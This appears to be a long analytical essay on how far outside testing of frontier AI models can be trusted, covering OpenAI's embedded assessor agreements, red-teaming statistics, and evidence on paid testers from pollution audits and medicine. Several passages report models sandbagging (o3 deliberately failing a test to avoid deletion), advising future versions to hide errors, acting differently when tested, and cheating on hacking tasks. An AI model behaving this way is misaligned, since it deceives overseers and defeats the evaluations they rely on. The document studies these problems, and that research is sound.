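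Keeping most of the 61 pages private is reasonable, because a detailed account of the holes in a monitoring system would help people evade it. But a note that OpenAI had removed a paragraph would be of little use to an attacker, and without such notes readers can't tell whether a summary is complete.

OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, so readers must rely on the company's statement. The statement also does not cover weaknesses that did not affect those safeguards. However, OpenAI was expanding the system during the visit, and the researchers assessed it as it stood on or before 21 July, so some of the findings may have been out of date when the summary appeared on 22 October.

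Still, two people found these weaknesses in three weeks, in a system that OpenAI's own staff had built and were working on. That is good evidence that inside access helps testers find weaknesses, even though the public can't judge how serious these ones were.

### The October dismissals

Evaluators inside a company also need its employees to explain what they are looking at. Around the start of October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

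The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces Korbak's account of his firing. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had complained in his exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

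OpenAI gives a quite different account. In a statement of 9 October, printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes an earlier statement to the *Wall Street Journal* in which OpenAI accused the three of mishandling information "outside established company procedures".

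OpenAI did not describe the further breach in its statement, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because an employee whose job is to talk to METR could still have passed on something the company had not cleared, perhaps without realising it.

For outside testing, the effect on the remaining staff may matter more than what these three researchers actually did. An employee who knows that colleagues lost their jobs after working with METR, but not where they overstepped, has good reason to say as little as possible to the next evaluator. The three made a similar point in their letter, and Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the affair to pull back from METR. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. About five weeks later it named METR as one of them, so Korbak's fear, at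 least, did not come true.

### The four agreements of November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the firms receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on their task. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and discussions with the staff responsible. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

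The four have rather different jobs:

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, with training data, test results and flagged behaviour |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
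| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The internals of the models, which it analyses on its own platform |
| Transluce | Gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training | OpenAI's own tests |

(Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.)

According to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. It has also provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's monitors a second time. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is right, Goodfire is probably not desperate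 for OpenAI's approval, but it is odd for an assessor to examine a company that wanted to buy it.

Apollo's terms have attracted the most attention and best show how an embedded assessment can restrict a tester. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six of its people to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the training and controls that keep it or its successors in line. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites a reason for concern, OpenAI's own report that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user.

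Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Its access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

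OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee who isn't on the list therefore can't raise a concern with Apollo without the company finding out, and after the October dismissals few are likely to try. It is less clear what access the other three assessors have. OpenAI listed discussions with staff among the resources available, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four really seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

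Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement confirming it. For example, if an engineer mentioned over lunch that a monitor had been switched off for a weekend, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records. Without those records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could not report what the engineer said, but it could tell its readers that the company had declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

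An attestation has an advantage over informal conversation because the company has to stand behind it. METR used an early form of attestation in 2025, when it asked OpenAI to fill in an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. For example, a tester who reads a model's reasoning for signs of cheating needs to know whether the developer trained the model to make its reasoning look innocent. The developer is best placed to answer that, but a false answer would mislead the tester too.

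A refusal is harder to interpret. OpenAI might decline because the engineer was wrong, the engineer was right, or an honest answer would reveal something confidential. Readers still learn that there is a gap and roughly how much it matters, which is more than they would learn from silence.

**Redaction.** OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two planned reports, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion. It cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can still assess them. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the agreement.

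They are a clear improvement on the summer's pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions on their own. They also go further than the 2025 contract excerpts, which did not limit OpenAI's reasons for withholding approval. But Apollo may still launder evidence in Shlegeris's sense. If OpenAI redacts the facts and leaves the conclusion, readers will know something is missing but will have to trust Apollo about what it means.

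If Apollo thinks a refusal or redaction is unjustified, its main remedy is to say so publicly. This can put some pressure on OpenAI, which wants people to believe the assessment. It works less well when the two disagree about what is really confidential, because readers can't see the material and judge for themselves. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can also request conversations with employees who are not on the approved list, but OpenAI decides whether to grant those requests.

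### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

Many safety researchers think the company hasn't given outside assessors the access an employee has. Von Arx objected that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said it would be strange to call someone an employee if they had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Employees also help outsiders find their blind spots, so an assessor who may speak only to people chosen by the company could miss a problem that nobody on the list knows about.

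Transluce, one of the four, said at the start that its access for the assessment was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to do it, and he thinks the four assessors are credible. But he concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He finds it telling that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the promise of 12 September.

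OpenAI has replied partly that the field is new, telling NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Reuters has reported that companies also worry that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, which is plausible because people often move between evaluators and laboratories.

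These are decent arguments for starting with a limited pilot, but OpenAI hasn't yet kept its promise on the ordinary meaning of "employee-like". Fear of leaks would justify keeping assessors out of some files, but it is a weaker reason for restricting which employees they can listen to, because assessors already sign confidentiality agreements and Apollo's staff work on OpenAI's equipment.

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not giving Apollo the access it had promised. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, he said that OpenAI had interpreted the entire scope of the assessment as part of the training of one model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, and said he was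 disappointed that Meinke was trying to influence decisions during talks. Chen said that the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI has not explained which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate. Both men could be describing the same access, since a very large training run provides a lot of material but is only part of how one model was made. The important question is whether that material is enough to check the four claims. Records of one run might show whether it rewarded subversion, but establishing that no model has attempted subversion during internal use would also require records of how OpenAI's staff and agents have used the models since.

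Nightingale similarly wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient for what Apollo has to check. Its researchers predict that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. As of 5 December, Apollo's final report had no set date.

If its report were inconclusive, Apollo would face a dilemma that Shlegeris describes in his notes. Assessors who lack access can give the company a bad mark, which encourages disclosure but lets the company reply that the assessors don't know what they are talking about. Or they can give their best guess, but then a company that is doing worse than people expect gains by hiding it. Apollo's terms let it avoid both options by stating which questions it could not assess and why. That would be more honest, but OpenAI could still have avoided a bad finding by withholding the evidence for it.

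## How much a finding proves

Even an assessor with complete access would find it easier to prove that a model has a flaw than that it has none. A tester who gets a chatbot to explain how to disable a hospital alarm can share the prompt, and anyone with the same version of the model can try it. But if two weeks of attacks fail, the tester can only list them, and repeating them wouldn't show whether a better attacker would have succeeded.

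When a tester reports finding no serious flaw, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was. A demonstrated flaw depends much less on the tester. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses the difference as the ratio of a result's probability if the model is dangerous to its probability if the model is safe. If a procedure reports a harmful ability by mistake 1 time in 100, a reproduced example is about 100 times as likely to come from a model that has the ability as from one that lacks it. When the harmful output is rare, finding no flaw has a ratio close to 1, because the tester would probably have found nothing in a dangerous model either.

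A clean report can be stronger evidence than a report of a failure when failures are common and the dispute is about how common. Kaur gives the example of a 520-prompt test meant to show whether a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time or half as often. At 1%, the tester would expect about five harmful answers. Seeing none shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Seeing one also shifts them towards the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because one is still fewer than five. This is useful for everyday failures, such as rude or biased answers, but much less so for rare and catastrophic ones.

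### The rule of three

A test in which every attempt fails limits how common a problem can be. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true success rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one success. Statisticians can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3/n, which they call the rule of three. For 300 attempts with no successes, the limit is about 1%.

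If a model gives no harmful answer to any of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used adversarial test set, its harm rate is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, by Kaur's calculation. But if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the test would still find no harmful answers 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, or about 300,000 if the true rate is 1 in 100,000.

Red-teaming violates the assumptions behind these numbers because the attempts are not independent. A good attacker learns from each failure and changes the next prompt. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 prompts in this way has run one trial rather than 100. With one trial, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95%, which rules out almost nothing. Five separate campaigns, each started from scratch by a different attacker, would lower the limit to 45%, and that limit applies to how often such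 campaigns succeed.

Fixed lists of prompts have a milder version of the problem, since they often contain many variants of a few templates. A model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of only 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 153 independent ones.

The rule's upper limit on the success rate also applies only to attempts like those in the test. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so this doesn't show how well the test prompts resemble real attacks. Real attackers also don't pick prompts at random. If 1 phrasing in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards, the average success rate is tiny, but anyone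 who has learned that phrasing can use it every time.

### Effort and elicitation

The number of attempts is a poor measure of red-teaming, so readers need to know how good the attempts were. That depends partly on how much time the testers had, and SecureBio had too little when it tested GPT-6 Astra.

Elicitation, which means getting a model to show the best it can do, takes skill as well as time. A poor prompt can make a capable model look incapable. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models can tell a test from real use, and found that questions that brought out this ability very well in one model worked hardly better than chance on others. A tester who had used only those questions would have wrongly reported that the other models lacked the ability.

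Testers with limited access also miss flaws. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) complained that outsiders could usually only send inputs and read outputs. Some testers have since had much deeper access, and a result from UK AISI suggests why they need it. The institute gave models a task history that already contained reasoning about sabotage. In 65% of the cases where Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its private reasoning did not match what it presented to the user, compared with 5–8% for two earlier Claude models. UK AISI does not know the cause. A tester who saw only the outputs could have mistaken much of the sabotage for honest work.

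Kaur recommends a positive control: running the same attack on a model already known to have the flaw. If a team breaks that model nine times out of ten, its failure to break a new one is informative. The team should also know how often it reports success against acceptable models. If it reports success against 90% of flawed models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed attack cuts the odds of a flaw to a ninth of their previous value. If it reports success against 85% of acceptable models, the odds fall by only a third. Kaur writes that developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often testers break them.

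### Models that recognise tests

Even a team that passes this check may be misled, because a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did best in its family.

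Recognising a test when asked about it and behaving better because of it are different kinds of awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studies them separately in 37 open models and warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind was measured.

The best evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, reported in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). The researchers edited the models' written reasoning and counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being in a test and rarer when they added such thoughts. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the thoughts themselves.

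The same project shows how a clean report can make a model look better than it is. Training against scheming cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, but it also made models recognise tests more often, so some of the improvement may exist only in tests. On conversations meant to represent real use, deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a much smaller proportional drop, though OpenAI cautions that it measured the two differently. Apollo Research wants to know why a model's behaviour changed as well as by how much, because a model that has learned to hide its scheming would look the same from outside as one that has stopped.

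More recent results mostly point the same way. *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and the scenes that look most like tests may also be the most obviously dangerous. Suspicion also didn't always lead the model to act safely. In one episode it wrote that refusing might be the correct answer, decided that the test probably required pouring the liquid, and poured it.

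Models can also do badly on purpose. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test in which o3 found a hidden note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed the test. A model that did this on a test of dangerous abilities would appear harmless.

UK AISI has been fairly open that a clean test result may not show how a model behaves in real use. Its researchers placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory as research assistants and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). They also checked whether the models could tell the simulation from real use, which gives readers a basis for discounting the clean result but doesn't show by how much.

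When a model recognises that it is being tested, positive findings suffer less than negative ones, but they can still become unreliable. Li and colleagues point out that a model might misbehave because it realises that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. A high score can also misrepresent a model's skill. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that UK AISI found all five models in a set of hacking tests broke the rules to reach the answer, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Testers therefore have to check how a model solved a task before they treat the solution as proof of skill.

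Researchers disagree about how much testing can still prove. OpenAI's Dan Selsam has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe nobody is watching. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat in pursuit of any very long-term goal. These views are compatible if Selsam is mainly describing a trend in newer models.

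### The tester's interests

So far we have assumed that the tester is honest. To account for the tester's interests, we can use Bayes' rule, which calculates how a report changes the probability of a flaw. The numbers below are invented.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 300 have a serious flaw, so each model has a 30% chance of having one before any test. A neutral tester detects half of the flawed models and raises a false alarm on 2% of the sound ones, which makes 150 correct alarms and 14 false ones. A model flagged by the tester therefore has a 91% chance of being flawed (150 in 164). The other 836 models get clean reports, but 150 of them are flawed, so a model with a clean report still has an 18% chance of having a flaw.

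A commissioned tester has the same skill, but readers see a clean report in place of half its alarms. A hostile tester, perhaps a competitor, searches harder and detects 80% of flaws, but it also raises a false alarm on 20% of sound models.

| Tester (all inputs invented) | Published alarms: correct / false | Chance of a flaw after an alarm | Clean reports: flawed / sound models | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
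|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 150 / 14 | 91% | 150 / 686 | 18% |
| Commissioned | 75 / 7 | 91% | 225 / 693 | 25% |
| Hostile | 240 / 140 | 63% | 60 / 560 | 10% |

The commissioned tester's alarms are as credible as the neutral tester's, because suppression removes correct and false alarms in equal proportion. Its clean reports are weak evidence, lowering the chance of a flaw only from 30% to 25%. The hostile tester's alarms leave a lot of doubt, but its clean reports are the most reassuring in the table. Alarms from a commissioned tester and clean reports from a hostile one therefore deserve the most weight.

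This conclusion depends on which alarms a company can talk its tester out of. If the tester still reports half of the correct alarms but only a quarter of the false ones, 96% of reported alarms are correct. But the company might fight hardest against the correct alarms, since those could delay a launch. If the tester reports only a quarter of those and all of the false ones, the figure drops to 73%. Finding out how paid testers behave requires evidence, and most of the studies come from fields other than AI.

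The hostile tester's clean report is convincing only because the tester searched harder. If the hostile tester detected only half of the flaws and kept its 20% rate of false alarms, a clean report would leave a 21% chance of a flaw, slightly worse than the neutral tester's 18%. Clean reports from hostile testers are probably also rare, because a company that finds no faults in a competitor's model has little reason to publish that result.

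Several clean reports are better evidence than one, but the extra reports often add less than they seem to. If two neutral testers missed flaws independently, a clean report from the second would reduce the chance of a flaw from 18% to 10%. But two teams that had the same four days with the same restricted version of the model would probably miss many of the same flaws, so the second report would add little.

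### Two economic models of interested testimony

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study how much a decision-maker can learn from people who have a stake in the decision and can withhold information but not falsify it. In that case, a sufficiently shrewd decision-maker may need only one informant, however biased.

Suppose several developers each hold a reliable safety grade for their own model, and readers know these grades exist. The developer with the best grade publishes it. Readers conclude that the silent developers did worse, so the one with the second-best grade now gains by publishing too. This continues until only the developer with the worst grade is silent, and readers can infer that its grade is the worst. This reasoning works only if readers know what information matters and what each party wants.

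A reader who lacks that knowledge can sometimes rely on competition instead. If two parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, each wants to reveal what the other wants to hide, so the reader can listen to both. When their interests are less opposed, Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed reader.

AI testing fails to meet these conditions in several ways. One is that readers often don't know whether a finding exists. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* illustrates the effect on the argument with a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive, and who announces good results but keeps quiet about bad ones. Buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one, so they think better of a poor product than they should. A developer whose testers work under confidentiality agreements is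 in much the same position as the seller.

Competition between developers and their critics is an unreliable way to bring out the facts when developers control access to the models. Before a launch, a critic of OpenAI usually needs the company's permission to examine anything it would like to hide. Many readers also lack the expertise to question what they are told. A minister who reads that a model refused every dangerous question may not think to ask whether it would still refuse if someone removed its safeguards.

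Milgrom and Roberts start with parties who already have the information. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) examines how to get people to look for it. As *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) describes the model, a decision-maker can move policy in either of two opposite directions or leave it alone. There may be evidence for each change. Finding it takes effort that nobody else can verify, so the decision-maker can pay investigators only according to the final decision.

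A regulator reviewing a chatbot's filter on biology questions could tighten it, loosen it or keep it as it is. Evidence that the chatbot helps people make weapons favours tightening, and evidence that it turns away vaccine researchers favours loosening. If the regulator finds both, it keeps the filter. Suppose one investigator looks for both kinds of evidence and is paid only if the filter changes. After finding the weapons evidence, the investigator would be foolish to look for evidence about the researchers, because finding it would leave the filter unchanged and lose the investigator the fee. But if the regulator paid when the filter stayed the same, the investigator could collect the fee without looking for any evidence.

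Dewatripont and Tirole solve this with two advocates, one for each change, who get paid only if their own side wins. Each advocate is biased, but together they investigate both sides. Suppose each has a 40% chance of finding evidence if they look. An advocate wins if they find something and the other doesn't, which happens 24% of the time, so a fee of a little over four times the cost of searching is enough to make it worthwhile.

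Relying on opposing advocates requires that both can investigate their side, that neither can forge or conceal evidence, and that the decision-maker can understand what they find. In AI, the developer has the model, the records and most of the computing power, and it may earn billions from a release. The outsider who would argue against release has much less access and often no reward for winning. Rules against payment that depends on the result, such as SecureBio's, make sense for a tester who is supposed to be neutral, but they forbid the kind of reward that motivates an advocate and leave nobody with a strong financial reason to prove that a model is dangerous. Prize competitions come closer to providing one, such as the public red-teaming challenge in which OpenAI offered $500,000 in 2025.

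Having the advocates search in turn might help a little. Beniers and colleagues show that when both search at once over a longer period, an early discovery by one can discourage the other, so the decision-maker has to pay more to keep both working. If one goes first, the decision-maker can set the second advocate's reward based on what the first found. This costs less, but the decision takes longer or rests on less evidence. A developer that presents its case for release before outsiders start looking for flaws in it already follows this order.

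### Reproducing a finding, and disagreeing about it

Reproducible evidence avoids many of these problems because readers no longer have to guess at the tester's motives. In the invented example, the chance of a real flaw was 63% after an alarm from the hostile tester and 91% after one from the commissioned tester. Suppose a third party then repeats the attack, and the repeat succeeds for 95% of real flaws and 2% of false alarms. If it succeeds, the chances rise to about 99% and almost 100%, so it hardly matters who raised the alarm. If it fails, the chance that the hostile tester found a real flaw falls to 8%.

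The tester has to publish enough for others to check the finding. Chatbots give different answers to the same prompt, so one bad answer may be hard to repeat, and the report should state how many of the attempts succeeded. It should also name the exact version of the model, because developers change their models and a failed attempt to repeat the result may only mean that the flaw has been fixed. If a prompt is too dangerous to publish, a government institute or another trusted laboratory can repeat the attack. The public then has to trust that body instead of the original tester, which still helps if the body has no stake in the result.

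People who agree that an attack works may still disagree about how serious it is because they count its successes differently. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which recorded harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had drawn five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many of those were harmful. A critic can truthfully say that about 1% of the prompts produced harmful answers, and a defender can reply that users receive individual answers, and that a smaller share of those may have been harmful.

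Experts may disagree about how much a chatbot's output would help a criminal. One virologist might conclude that its instructions skip the hardest step, while another might think a patient amateur could work that step out. Settling this requires evidence of what people can do with the instructions, which is much harder to collect and can't be obtained by repeating the prompt.

Finally, a developer and a regulator may agree on the probability of a flaw but disagree about what to do. Kaur sets out the standard decision rule, which is to release the model only if the odds of a serious flaw are below the harm from a needless delay divided by the harm from an unsafe release. After the neutral tester's clean report in the example, the chance of a flaw was 18%, or odds of about 1 to 4.6. A developer that thinks an unsafe release would be three times as bad as a needless delay should release the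 model. A regulator that thinks it would be 100 times as bad should refuse, and would need six independent clean reports from equally good neutral testers to change its mind.

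## Evidence from other fields on testers paid by one side

In the invented example, readers never saw half of the commissioned tester's alarms. Researchers have measured how real testers behave when one side hires them, though in pollution control, criminal law and medicine rather than AI. Others have studied whether readers adjust for who paid. These are separate questions, because readers may trust a biased tester or dismiss an honest one.

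### Whether payment changes what testers find

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its own audit firm, which reports to both the factory and the state regulator. The High Court set up this system in 1996 with safeguards that look strict. For example, a firm can't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and it can lose its licence for filing a false report.

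Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the audits unreliable. A factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000. Some auditors were presumably not taking the measurements.

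The economists and the regulator changed the rules for a random half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, each of these factories had to use an auditor whom the economists picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, and engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers', ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half. Towards the end, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old rules.

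These visits showed that auditors under the old rules had often made up their results. The auditors reported 7% of factories above the limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. The auditors probably favored readings just below the limit because a narrow pass attracts less attention than an excellent one.

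The pattern held across all the pollutants:

| Rules | Readings within the limit, as the engineers measured them | Readings within the limit, as the auditors reported them | Chance that a report of "within the limit" was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 56% | 85% | At most 66% |
| New | 62% | 67% | At most 92% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming auditors never reported a clean reading as a breach. If they sometimes did, the real chances were lower. Under the old rules, a good report lowered the estimated chance of a breach only from 44% to about 34%, so the regulator learned little from it. Under the new rules, it lowered the estimate from 38% to perhaps 8%.

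The improvement came from the same firms reporting differently under the new rules, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. When the economists compared each firm only with itself, readings taken under the new rules were 18 percentage points less likely to show a factory within the limit. A stricter comparison, which also subtracts the engineers' readings, finds a difference in the same direction but is too imprecise to rule out chance.

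About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished offenders. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was only slightly over the limit. The average reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

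The experiment's main limitation is that the researchers introduced all the changes together, so it can't isolate the effect of who pays. Two findings suggest that the accuracy bonus and the checks contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, and audit firms whose work the engineers had recently checked became more accurate at factories under the old rules, probably because they realised that somebody might check there too. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees would have achieved much without the checks. They also followed the reform for only two years, and auditors might eventually have started colluding with the engineers.

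Factories could reward auditors for false readings, but testers may favour the side that hired them even without such an obvious incentive. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, by Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, tested this with forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. The researchers offered 118 of them a two-day workshop on assessing sexual offenders in return for paid consulting work, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. The experiment's 108 participants all reviewed the same case files, but the researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

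The experts scored how dangerous four offenders were on two standard measures. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them rated the offenders as more dangerous than those who thought the defence had. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* calls the effect "dramatic" and says it was much larger on the more subjective measure.

Both groups were paid, so the difference came from the side they thought they were on. The study therefore tests the effect of allegiance well, but not the effect of payment. It suggests that a flat fee, or even no fee, doesn't guarantee a neutral judgement. However, the comparison can't show which group was closer to the truth, because a gap between the two sides could mean that both were biased or that only one was.

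Murrie told UVA Health that the adversarial process was sometimes "distorting the truth" it was supposed to bring out. This is a problem for Dewatripont and Tirole's case for opposing advocates, which assumes that neither side can falsify evidence. These experts could distort the truth without forging anything, by making a few judgement calls in their own side's favour, perhaps without noticing.

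Medicine has far more evidence, because manufacturers pay for many trials of their own drugs and devices. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviews research comparing company-sponsored studies with ones that had other sponsors. It covers 75 papers, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*. Posts about the review collected by Altmetric quote its main result, that company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 independently funded studies favoured a drug, we would expect about 64 of 100 company-funded ones to do so.

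Conclusions also matched results less often in company-sponsored studies than in other studies (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98, six papers). Someone who reads only the conclusion may therefore get a better impression of the drug than the results justify.

Standard checks for flaws in a study's methods did not explain the difference. *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) lists other ways sponsors can influence a result, including how they frame the question and which results they report. For example, if a company compares its new painkiller with too low a dose of an old one, the trial could be run impeccably and still give a misleading answer.

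But nobody assigned sponsors to these studies at random. Companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs they have good reason to expect will work, in which case some of the difference is real. The review also gives no estimate of how much sponsors exaggerate a drug's benefits, because 19 papers on that question reported their data too differently to combine. The evidence is also getting old, as the literature search for the later journal version by Lundh and colleagues ended in 2015.

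Together, the three bodies of evidence make it likely that testers who depend on one side tend to favour it, but it is less clear how much of this is due to the money. The best evidence that changing the whole arrangement helps comes from Gujarat, where the same firms reported differently when the rules changed.

### Whether readers discount paid findings

The Gujarat regulator had largely stopped relying on the audits before the experiment began. It thought they were too inaccurate to use for enforcement, so its staff gave most of them only a formal review. The factories then asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the regulator wasn't following up on them, but they lost. Such widespread distrust can make even an honest report useless. A clean factory that had paid for a proper audit would have had trouble proving it was clean.

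Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues tested this kind of distrust in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012). They sent American specialists in internal medicine short summaries of trials of three made-up drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. Each of the 269 participants read three summaries (The Incidental Economist, *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*). The researchers randomly varied how rigorous the trial was and whether the summary listed the funder as a large drug company, listed it as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or didn't mention a funder.

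The doctors could tell good methods from bad ones and trusted rigorous trials more, but they trusted trials less when a company had funded them. BioCentury's *NEJM editor* (2012) reports that they were half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded trial with the same methods. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that company funding reduced their trust by a similar amount for high-quality and low-quality studies.

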